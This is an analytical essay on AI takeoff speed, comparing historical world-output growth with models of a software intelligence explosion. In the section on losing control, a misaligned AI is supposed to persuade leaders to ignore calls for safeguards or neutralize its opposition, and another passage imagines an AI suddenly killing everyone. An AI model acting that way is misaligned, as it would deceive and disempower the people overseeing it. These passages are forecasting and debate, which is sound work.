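The essay *1960* gives an example of how abruptly population can become infinite when *e* is 1. Population starts at 100 million in the year 1, takes 1,000 years to double and reaches only 1.6 billion by 1875, but it would become infinite around the year 2000.

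The formula works for any quantity that drives its own growth, including AI software, although *e* can be very different there.

### What history shows

Estimates of world output go back thousands of years, so it's possible to see which ratios have actually occurred. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put together one such series, and Davidson used it to calculate doubling times from 5000 BC onwards. The later part looks like this:

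| Year | Doubling time in years | Equivalent yearly growth | Ratio to the previous doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1,055 | 0.07% | 0.5 |
| 1500 | 539 | 0.13% | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 223 | 0.31% | 2.4 |
| 1870 | 83 | 0.84% | 2.7 |
| 1913 | 33 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 31 | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 1962 | 26 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 23 | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 19 | 3.7% | 1.2 |

Some of the doubling times are calculated from growth rates rather than completed doublings. For example, only 50 years separate 1820 from 1870, but the doubling time for 1870 is 83 years.

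Before 1100, the ratios range from 0.9 to 2.3. The four between 1100 and 1913 are all between 2 and 3, and the five since then are all below 2. So the ratio never reached Davidson's threshold for a fast takeoff, even during the Industrial Revolution, when growth accelerated for longer than at any other time in the table.

Davidson's earlier report on economic growth for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy gives a reason why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people began having fewer children as they became richer, which broke the loop. AI might restore it, because a richer world could build more AI workers.

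Roodman fitted a version of the accelerating-growth model to the data from 10,000 BC to 2019. His version includes random shocks, such as an epidemic that could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The best estimate of *e* was 0.55, which gives a ratio of about 1.5. The median date at which output would become infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and the Earth receives a limited flow of energy. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either surge or collapse. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues similarly projected that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate has instead roughly halved since its peak in 1968.

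Growth has been much more uneven than a constant ratio of 1.5 would imply. In a less technical account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman describes fitting the model only to the data before each date and comparing its predictions with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low. A model with one constant *e* therefore fails to capture both the speed of industrialization and the slowdown that followed.

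### Has a fast takeoff happened before?

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies Christiano's test to the whole record. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for any time when the economy doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
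- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. This period includes the beginning of agriculture.

The second case depends on an extrapolation. Near the end of the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. Doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace.

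The period after 1300 nearly qualifies, since output doubled in the next 300 years but had not doubled in the previous 1,200. It doesn't count because output had already doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have no precedent in the last 5,000 years, though the spread of farming might be an earlier one. This is weak evidence against a fast takeoff, since it shows only that human economic growth rarely accelerates so suddenly.

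### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a series of exponential "growth modes" rather than continuous acceleration. In this account, the economy's doubling time stays roughly constant for a long time, and then the economy moves to a new mode that is more than a hundred times faster.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
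|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

The first row measures brain size because there was no economy before humans. The world has not reached the 6.3-year doubling time given for industry. In Hanson's model, the midpoint of the transition to industry is in 2020, and growth keeps accelerating until the transition is complete.

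These drops are far larger than any ratio in Davidson's table, but they compare whole eras rather than successive doublings. A 140-fold drop is about seven halvings. If the halvings are spread evenly over seven successive doublings of output, each ratio is about 2, and the transition is slow by Davidson's standard. If the whole drop happens between one doubling and the next, the ratio is 140.

How sharp a transition is therefore matters more than how large it is. Hanson estimates the sharpness by combining the output of the old mode, *x*, with that of the new mode, *y*:

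total output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, the two add up. A larger *a* makes the switch more sudden, and an *a* close to 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move from farming to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm equipment. Hanson and AI Impacts both find a sudden change around the start of agriculture and a gradual one around the Industrial Revolution.

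Hanson then asks what would happen if another mode arrived and the economy sped up by a similar factor. The economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the transition would probably begin within a century. Hanson illustrates this with a transition as gradual as the one from farming to industry. In the illustration, the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. A transition can therefore be gradual relative to the size of the change and still take only a few years.

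The forecast relies on at most three past transitions, one of which involves brain size. Hanson tested the method by fitting the model only to data up to 1900. It then predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output grew 37-fold. The estimated doubling time for industry was 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but the midpoint of the transition moved from 2020 to 2060. Hanson concludes that the model is better at estimating how fast a mode grows than when it arrives.

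If growth accelerates continuously, as in Roodman's model, the economy should pass through ten-year and five-year doublings on the way to one-year doublings. In Hanson's account, it could grow steadily for decades and then speed up within a few years, so a long period without acceleration is little evidence of what comes next.

### How good the ancient figures are

Figures for world output in periods as early as 5000 BC are estimates, because nobody measured it at the time. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC, $1.6 billion, is an estimated four million people multiplied by $400 a year, which is roughly what a person needs to survive. For later dates before 1500, Roodman fills gaps in the data on income per person by assuming that it rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in the series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose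 after the Black Death because fewer workers were left.

The population figures are also partly guesswork. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote in a standard source that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used an estimate of about half a million people that appears to contain a simple mistake. Roodman found that the land area and population density behind it give 9.65 million.

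Hanson and AI Impacts both relied on a data series from DeLong (1998). Ordinary statistics don't fully capture the value of new kinds of goods, so DeLong multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by four, a choice DeLong called "somewhat" arbitrary. This adds two doublings in two centuries. Christiano used the series without this adjustment, which gives historical ratios of up to 3.

Errors like these matter because a ratio compares two growth rates that share a data point. If output doubled twice, taking 1,000 years each time, the true ratio is 1. If the middle output estimate is 25% too high, the first doubling appears to take 756 years and the second 1,475, and the ratio falls to 0.5. If it is 25% too low, the ratio rises to 2.4. One of Roodman's sources gives an uncertainty of 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Errors of this size could produce all the variation in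 Davidson's table before 1100.

The long-run average is more reliable. Roodman lowered all the ancient figures by up to 63%, then raised them to as much as 2.7 times their original values. The estimate of *e* stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, which corresponds to ratios of about 1.4 to 1.5. But this test moves every figure in the same direction, so it doesn't show how independent errors would affect the estimate.

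The choice of period can matter more than the errors. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds that a model of this general kind may no longer predict growth towards infinity when a key parameter is estimated from more recent data. Garfinkel also thinks the model exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times, and concludes that history gives less reason to expect explosive growth than people often think.

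The evidence on fast takeoffs is even weaker, because both of AI Impacts' possible precedents happened before 3000 BC, a period for which there are only a few estimates, thousands of years apart.

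## Objections to world output as the yardstick

Even with perfect data, world output might be the wrong measure of takeoff speed. Critics argue that it reacts to AI too late, or too abruptly, to show how fast AI itself is improving.

Output does have advantages, since governments already measure it and nobody has to decide what twice as much intelligence would mean. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses output to measure AI's impact on the world because it is correlated with military power, technological progress and how much a civilization can produce. Davidson also expects growth to hold steady or slow down unless advanced AI or some other rare breakthrough arrives, so if growth accelerated and nothing else could explain it, AI would be the likely cause.

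The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* adds that it's risky to judge AI by a list of tasks chosen in advance. Real-world impact may require tasks that nobody thought to include, whereas productivity growth reflects useful work of any kind.

### Losing control before growth speeds up

Daniel Kokotajlo argues that what matters most is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks it will probably come before growth in world output noticeably accelerates, possibly by years.

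Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but they may require different abilities and come after different delays. To accelerate the whole economy, AI has to do many people's jobs more cheaply than they do, and companies have to design products and build factories. A single AI that costs $1 million a day to run might be enough to bring a political faction to power. A misaligned AI might not even need to change who is in power if it could persuade the people in charge to keep ignoring those who call for more safeguards. People could also cause the point of no return, for example by using AI for persuasion until public debate is too damaged to deal with the risks from AI.

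Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, while world output was still roughly on its old trend.

One reply is that growth in Europe was already unusual by then. The population of the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, compared with 0.09% and 0.18% for the world. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output.

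Christiano still expects output to accelerate first. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano's reason is that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better AI exists. Davidson agrees with Kokotajlo that economic signs may appear only long after AI has become dangerous.

Kokotajlo would instead define a slow takeoff by conditions shortly before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower if people have already seen smaller AI failures, if many of them are worried, if AI systems are diverse and many projects are near the front, and if the world has already become very strange. He gives two scenarios in which output points the other way:

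- **Slow by Kokotajlo's conditions, fast by output.** Weaker AI makes large profits and alarms everyone, but new technology takes years to spread through the economy. By the time robots and self-driving cars are common enough to affect growth, AI research has produced something far more powerful. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300%.
- **Fast by Kokotajlo's conditions, slow by output.** A government takes over the major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralizes its opposition, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

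These conditions are closer to what people care about but much harder to measure. Kokotajlo admits that his definition has no precise criteria, so two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the takeoff was slow.

### Normal growth until a sudden end

In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. By Christiano's test, a takeoff is fast if the first one-year doubling of output comes before a four-year doubling. If the AI then consumed the solar system within days, and this counted as a doubling of output, the takeoff would be fast by this test whether AI had improved gradually for 20 years or appeared out of nowhere. We therefore couldn't tell from the result how the AI's abilities had grown.

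Yudkowsky argues that growth stays steady because regulation, not a lack of cleverness, holds back most of the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the years of delay come from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Cheaper construction doesn't help much either where building houses is illegal. On this view, output stays on trend until an AI is powerful enough to get around governments altogether.

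*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* makes a similar complaint and suggests a separate term for a world that has very strong AI tools but hasn't become rich from them.

Christiano replied that there is plenty left to improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some countries might refuse to build these things, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He also complained that Yudkowsky's view is very hard to test because it predicts extraordinary events at the end but nothing unusual beforehand.

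They found one possible test, which was whether output would grow by 10% in some year before any such catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky doubted it, and said that 10% growth clearly caused by widespread AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. A rebound from a pandemic wouldn't count. They didn't agree on a bet that night, and one difficulty was that Yudkowsky couldn't win until the world ended.

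### Steady AI progress can look sudden

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely affects the total.

Suppose AI accounts for 1% of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output starts at 100.

| Year | AI | Everything else | Total | Growth in the past year |
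|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 105 | 109 | 5% |
| 4 | 16 | 111 | 127 | 10% |
| 6 | 64 | 118 | 182 | 24% |
| 8 | 256 | 125 | 381 | 53% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 133 | 1,157 | 80% |

The AI sector grows at a constant rate, but the growth rate of total output rises from 5% to 53% in six years. Total output takes about 23 years to double before year 0, and its next three doublings take 6.3, 1.8 and 1.3 years. The ratios between successive doubling times are therefore about 3.6, 3.6 and 1.4, while the AI sector's own ratio is always 1. So total output can come close to Davidson's threshold for a fast takeoff (a ratio of 4) just because a steadily growing sector has become a large share of it.

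By Christiano's test this example is slow, since output doubles between years 3 and 7 and never doubles within a single year. Christiano's reply to the essay shows how fast the AI sector would have to grow for the takeoff to count as fast. Suppose AI output triples every year and adds to human output. The total first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, taking the total from 2 to 4 times human output. In the four years before that, AI rose from almost nothing to 100%, so the total went from about 1 to 2. Any growth in human output makes this slightly more than a doubling, so the takeoff barely qualifies as slow.

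If human output grows by 3% a year, takeoff is fast when the AI sector grows by a factor of more than about 3.2 every year.

Christiano thought that the economic output of general AI systems was more than tripling each year when he wrote the reply, but he expected several things to make takeoff slower than this simple model implies:

- People and AI make each other more productive, so together they produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. AI then affects output earlier.
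- Buildings, machines and computers accumulate more slowly than AI labour, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace of research.
- Part of AI's recent growth comes from rapidly rising investment, which can't continue at the same rate forever.

However, only a small minority of people work on AI research, whereas a large share of AI systems might. AI could therefore speed up its own development once it does as much work as millions of people, long before it matches the billions in the wider economy. In that case, the measured speed of takeoff would depend heavily on how much value someone assigned to AI research.

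In this reply Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to 40–50%, but he put almost all of that probability on scenarios close to the dividing line. He gave less than 10% to the abrupt jump people usually mean by "fast". A forecast of a fast takeoff by this test may therefore differ little from a forecast of a slow one.

### Bottlenecks and price baskets

AI could also improve enormously without raising output much, because cognitive work is only one of the things an economy needs. More thinking can't replace the physical materials in a house, for example. In Davidson's model, if physical capital and technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold.

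A simplified formula shows where such a limit comes from. Let *K* be physical capital and *L* cognitive labour, both starting at 1:

output = (0.5 × *K*^−0.5 + 0.5 × *L*^−0.5)^−2

The negative exponents mean that neither input can fully make up for a shortage of the other. As *L* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and leaves 0.5^−2, which is 4. With *K* fixed at 1:

| Cognitive labour | Output |
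|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | 4 |

Increasing cognitive labour from 100 to 1,000 times its original level raises output by only 14%. Someone who tracked only output would conclude that AI progress had nearly stopped.

The limit disappears once technology improves or people build more physical capital, and AI could help with both. Davidson's model leaves out AI's effect on research in general, so in the model physical capital takes decades to start doubling every year. He considers this unrealistically slow, since billions of AGIs would probably need much less time to design robot factories that can reproduce themselves within a year.

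Economists disagree about how long bottlenecks would last. Jones and Tonetti's model of automation and growth in the United States treats output as a combination of interdependent tasks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects that new ideas in their model improve every task in the same general way. In practice, companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at whichever tasks were limiting output.

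Measured output can also hide progress because of how statisticians add up different goods. Suppose half of what people spend goes on things that AI makes ten times cheaper, and the price of everything else stays the same. The same money now buys 1.8 times as much of the original mix of goods. If AI makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the money buys 2.0 times as much. Making those goods a further thousand times cheaper adds only about 10% to measured output, because the other half now accounts for almost the whole price of the mix.

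Bottlenecks are a strong objection to using output to measure AI capabilities, but a weaker one to using it to measure impact. If people can get unlimited legal advice but only slightly more housing, a modest rise in output describes their situation fairly well. Davidson reports both kinds of measure and gives more weight to capabilities.

### Current growth and short timelines

World output hasn't accelerated so far. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's October figures for world growth as 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The forecast for the United States, where much of the AI industry is, is 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

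AI already affects world output figures, but mainly through spending on chips and data centres. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that strong AI investment is offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. The total is therefore hard to interpret, because growth of 3.1% could include a sizeable contribution from AI and an equally large loss from expensive oil.

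The *China Securities Journal*'s *IMF slightly raises its global growth forecast* (2026) reports that AI hardware and related technology make up more than a tenth of world trade in goods. Some studies find that AI makes people much more efficient at particular tasks, but its effect on whole economies still looks fairly small. Even in the IMF's scenario of high returns on AI investment, world output in 2029 is only 0.6% above the main forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, includes an extreme scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, which is still far from a doubling.

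These figures fit both sides of the 2021 exchange. Investment in AI has become large enough to matter to the world economy, as Christiano expected, while growth remains close to its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected.

They also make a slow takeoff by Christiano's test harder to reconcile with short timelines. Kokotajlo points out that a slow takeoff requires AI weaker than superintelligence to spread widely enough to double output over four years. If superintelligence is only a few years away, and output starts doubling every year soon after it arrives, there isn't enough time for that four-year doubling to happen first.

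If the IMF's forecasts are correct and the first one-year doubling of world output begins at the start of 2030, output would have to grow by an average of 37% a year in 2028 and 2029 for the takeoff to be slow. If the one-year doubling begins at the start of 2029, output would have to grow by 81% in 2028 alone.

Kokotajlo takes this conflict mostly as evidence against a slow takeoff. By his account, Cotra and Christiano took it mostly as evidence against AGI arriving within ten years, though Christiano also said that a fast takeoff was likely if AGI did arrive that soon.

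The test counts back from the first one-year doubling of output, not from superintelligence. If it takes many years after superintelligence to build enough factories and robots, output could still double over four years before it doubles in one. The takeoff would then count as slow even if weaker AI had never transformed the world, though Christiano meant the test to detect whether it had.

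## Why a software singularity can leave the ratio small

AI software could accelerate without limit even if each doubling took only slightly less time than the one before. Davidson counts a doubling-time ratio of 2 or less as slow and 4 or more as fast, so by this measure the takeoff would be slow even though it could be over within a year.

A software singularity, also called a software intelligence explosion, is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI software progress that happens because AI does the research, without any increase in computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts nearly everything except hardware as software, including model structure, training methods, data, prompts and scaffolding (surrounding programs that, for example, let a model use tools or split a job among several copies of itself).

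Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers. They find a way to run the same AI with half the computation, so the chips can now run 2,000. Each such improvement provides more researchers to look for the next one, but the next one is usually harder to find. Progress speeds up if the added researchers outweigh the added difficulty, and slows down if they don't.

This scenario assumes fixed computing power to test whether the loop can keep going without new chips. In practice the supply of chips would probably keep growing, which would make acceleration more likely. But Davidson considers the simplification useful because, if software improves much faster than hardware, the number of chips barely changes while software doubles several times.

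### The standard model

The usual model adapts an equation that economists use for technological progress:

d*A*/d*t* = *d* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*L* = *C* × *A*

*A* is the level of AI software, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. *L* is research labour, *C* is the fixed amount of computing power, and the *d* on the right is a constant. The second equation means that software twice as good supplies twice as much research labour.

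The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because people or AIs working side by side often try the same things. Davidson's rough guess for λ is 2/3. Duplication is less of a problem when software makes each AI think faster instead of adding more copies. With λ at 2/3, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 100 times as fast, while the same researchers thinking a thousand times as fast make progress 1,000 times as fast.

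The exponent β (beta) represents how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. If λ is 1, each doubling of software takes 2^β times as much work as the last. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

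Dividing one exponent by the other gives the returns to software research:

*r* = λ / β

This is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. When λ = 1, the equation implies that *A*^β rises in proportion to total research. If total research doubles, *A*^β doubles, so *A* doubles 1/β times. For example, if β is 0.5, then *r* is 2, and doubling total research makes the software four times as good. If λ is below 1, the same definition works as long as research effort grows at a steady rate.

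The model treats a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### How much shorter each doubling gets

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the growth rate of software:

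growth rate of *A* = *d* × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for accelerating growth, with *e* = λ − β. The doubling-time ratio is therefore

2^(λ−β) = 2^(λ(1 − 1/*r*))

Each time software doubles, the extra labour speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, and the harder problems slow it by a factor of 2^β. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel out and the doubling time stays constant. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *A* would reach infinity at a finite date.

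The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Extra work for each new doubling | Doubling-time ratio | Months until *A* would be infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | Never |
| 1.2 | 78% | 1.12 | 9.2 |
| 1.6 | 54% | 1.30 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 41% | 1.41 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 26% | 1.59 | 2.7 |

If λ is 2/3, the ratios for the last four rows fall to 1.08, 1.19, 1.26 and 1.36.

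The ratio stays below 2 however large *r* is. Davidson reaches this limit without the equation. Suppose a group of AGIs doubles its cognitive output from 10 to 20, and then from 20 to 40. The AGIs work twice as fast during the second doubling as during the first. If both doublings took the same amount of work, the second would take half as long, and the ratio would be 2. But the AGIs will probably have made the easiest improvements first, so the second doubling takes more work, which brings the ratio below 2, and duplicated effort lowers it further.

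The limit therefore depends on improvements getting harder to find. Davidson cites economic research that finds this pattern in the economy as a whole and in many fields. But AI smarter than any human might notice whole categories of improvement that people have missed. If each doubling took half as much work as the last, β would be −1, and with λ at 1 the ratio would be 4. That could happen for a few doublings, but it would be surprising if it continued for long.

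Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a more general model, in which researchers also need computing power for experiments. An exponent α, between 0 and 1, describes how much of the research depends on labour, and the ratio becomes

2^(λα−β)

Fixed computing power now holds progress back more. If α is 0.6, for example, the ratio can't exceed 1.52 even when λ is 1 and ideas hardly get harder to find. This version assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, acceleration eventually stops.

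The simpler formula is Forethought's formula with α set to 1, and the limit of 2 comes from Davidson. The tables and most of the worked examples are new calculations from the same equations.

### A millionfold improvement that counts as slow

If *r* is 1.2, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one month, the second doubling takes 27 days and the third takes 24.

| Doublings completed | Improvement in software | Months since the start | Length of the latest doubling |
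|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 times | 6.3 | 11 days |
| 20 | 1 million times | 8.3 | 3 days |
| 30 | 1 billion times | 8.9 | 1 day |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 9.2 | – |

Every ratio in this sequence is 1.12, well inside the range for a slow takeoff. If the first doubling took ten years instead of one month, the ratio would still be 1.12, but the process would last 92 years.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson concludes from the example of the self-improving AGIs that takeoff will probably be slow in the aftermath of AGI. "Slow" here means that the pace changes gradually, so this conclusion is consistent with Davidson's expectation that software progress will be extremely fast by the time AGI exists, even without a software singularity.

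In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer complains that Davidson's passage on takeoff speed in different domains uses ratios of doubling times, while most of the report uses another definition. The passage itself uses the time AI takes to go from having a minor effect on some domain, such as military power, to making that domain "go through the roof". The ratio appears shortly afterwards, in the example of the AGIs. The complaint is still fair, because "fast" means a short time in the passage and a sudden change of pace in the example.

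The reviewer also points out that infinite growth would require the delay between finding an improvement and using it to shrink towards zero.

Forethought allows for limits on software by reducing *r* by the same amount with each doubling, until *r* reaches zero at the best software possible. Forethought puts this limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

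Suppose the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, *r* starts at 1.2, λ and α are both 1, and the first doubling takes a month. The doublings get shorter until the seventh, which takes about 20 days, and then get longer. Improving software a thousandfold takes 7.7 months, compared with 6.3 without the limit, so the limit makes little difference early in the takeoff. It matters much more later, because the millionfold and billionfold improvements no longer follow within weeks.

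Progress can also be quick without a singularity, when *r* is below 1. Davidson gives an example where *r* is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the fastest doubling took one week, the next four would take 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, so software would improve 16-fold over those 30 weeks. The condition *r* > 1 therefore determines whether progress accelerates, but not whether people have time to respond.

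### Why *r* isn't the ratio

When *r* is 1.6 and λ is 1, each doubling is 1.30 times faster than the last. People sometimes mistake *r* for this doubling-time ratio, but with the same λ, a ratio of 1.6 would require *r* to be about 3.1.

It is easy to mistake *r* for the ratio because both are 1 when the doubling time is constant and above 1 when progress accelerates. But the gap between them widens as *r* rises. When *r* = 5, the ratio is only 1.74, which is a slow takeoff by Davidson's threshold, but someone who took *r* for the ratio would classify it as fast.

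It also makes the remaining time look too short. If the first doubling takes a month and each one is 1.6 times faster than the last, infinitely many doublings take 2.7 months in total. With *r* = 1.6 and λ = 1, they take 4.4 months.

Sources also define *r* differently. Forethought uses λα/β, which accounts for the need for experiments. If λ is 1, β is 0.5 and α is 0.6, then λ/β is 2, Forethought's *r* is 1.2, and the actual ratio is 1.07. Putting these two values of *r* into the simpler formula with λ = 1 gives ratios of 1.41 and 1.12, which are both too high. Calculating the ratio from *r* therefore requires knowing how *r* is defined and how much extra labour speeds up research.

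### A sudden start

The standard model begins once AI has taken over all the research. The ratio may be largest just before then, if progress jumps from a human pace to an AI pace.

Suppose software doubles every six months while people do most of the research, and automation makes it double six times as fast. The table compares a speedup that happens overnight with one spread evenly over four doublings.

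| Automation | Successive doubling times in months | Ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 6, 1 | 6 |
| Gradual | 6, 3.8, 2.4, 1.6, 1 | About 1.57 each time |

The overnight change is fast by Davidson's threshold and the gradual one is slow. Both end with software doubling every month, and the loop works the same way from then on. The gradual version's four doublings take less than nine months in total.

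More generally, spreading a speed-up of *F* evenly over at least log₂ *F* doublings keeps every ratio at 2 or below. Forethought assumes that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It imagines a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. An eightfold speed-up would count as slow if it were spread evenly over at least three doublings.

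Those three doublings may not take long. Forethought puts the recent doubling time of software at three months. If the next three doublings took 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 months, the eightfold speed-up would take about 80 days, and the ratio would never go above 2.

Davidson's example of a sudden start is more extreme. If cognitive output took a year to double just before AGI and a week just after, the ratio would be 52. He therefore thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely to come only from what happens after AGI, but could easily come from a quick transition to it.

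An even larger jump is possible in principle. In Davidson's example, software takes about two years to double with around 20,000 skilled workers. If the first AGIs could do the same work and the world's chips could run about 10 million of them, software might double in less than a day, roughly a thousand times as fast. The pace could jump this much within days only if AI went from doing less than 20% of software research tasks to doing all of them in that time, and a shortage of computing power didn't prevent the speed-up. If the same thousandfold speed-up were spread evenly over ten doublings, the ratios would be about 2 and theTK speed-up would take around two years.

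Davidson gives about a 6% chance to AI progress jumping by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress at once around human level. Davidson starts from AI Impacts' finding that about half of 38 technological trends contained a large jump, then divides by four because AI Impacts was looking for trends with jumps, and by four again because general intelligence is very broad and a jump needn't happen near human level. This leaves about 3%, which Davidson doubles because of the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. The adjustments are guesses, but they show why Davidson considers a literally overnight start unlikely. A transition that takes a few months is much easier to imagine, and it can also produce a large ratio if software was previously doubling only once a year or so.

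Even steady automation could produce most of its speed-up near the end. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some of the tasks in AI research, and the tasks left to people hold up the rest. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can make up for another, unlimited computing power would raise research output by at most:

- 1.8 times if AI can do 20% of the tasks;
- 5.9 times if it can do 50%;
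- about 370 times if it can do 90%.

The real gains would be smaller than the maximum because computing power is limited. But going from 50% to 90% of tasks automated raises the maximum speedup far more than going from 20% to 50%, so a smooth rise in automation can still lead to a fairly abrupt rise in the pace of research.

In this model, AI never does quite all of the research. Progress can still keep accelerating if the share left to people shrinks fast enough and AI becomes efficient fast enough at the tasks it can already do. The slower of these two processes determines the long-run ratio. Bottlenecks can therefore make the start more abrupt, but they can't raise the long-run ratio above what the same efficiency improvements would give with full automation.

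### Research labour that grows faster than software

The limit of 2 also assumes that doubling *A* only doubles the supply of research labour. Tadepalli allows for other possibilities with an exponent η (eta), so that labour is proportional to *A*^η. The ratio for software is then

2^(ηλ−β)

If η is 2, software that is twice as good supplies four times as much labour. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, this raises the ratio from 1.41 to 2.83, which is no longer slow.

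In Davidson's example of how this might happen, developers spend half of their computing power on training AI and half on running it, and then find a way to make both twice as efficient. They can run each AI with half the computation, which doubles the research. They can also train a more capable AI with the same computing power, which doubles it again.

Davidson bases the second doubling on experiments by Jones (2021) with AI that plays the board game Hex. In those experiments, using ten times as much computation in training cut the computation needed during play by a factor of 15, for the same level of performance. Research is much more varied than a board game, so the trade-off may be less favourable there.

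Davidson also makes a rougher estimate from human brains. A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points and 30% higher productivity. "Extrapolating heroically", Davidson estimates that a brain twice as large would be about eight times as productive. If doubling a learning algorithm's efficiency had the same effect, research labour would rise eightfold with each doubling. Suppose each doubling took 27% more work than the last, as in some of the image-recognition data Davidson uses. With λ at 1, the ratio would be 8/1.27, or about 6.3, which is well above the threshold for a fast takeoff.

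But that ratio measures the efficiency of the algorithm. If we measure research labour instead, one doubling of efficiency contains three doublings of labour, and the ratio for each of those is only 1.85. In general, the ratio for research labour is

2^(λ−β/η)

As long as computing power is fixed and ideas get harder to find, this stays below 2 no matter how large η is. Davidson's limit therefore holds for the AGIs' cognitive output, but not necessarily for the quality of the software that produces it.

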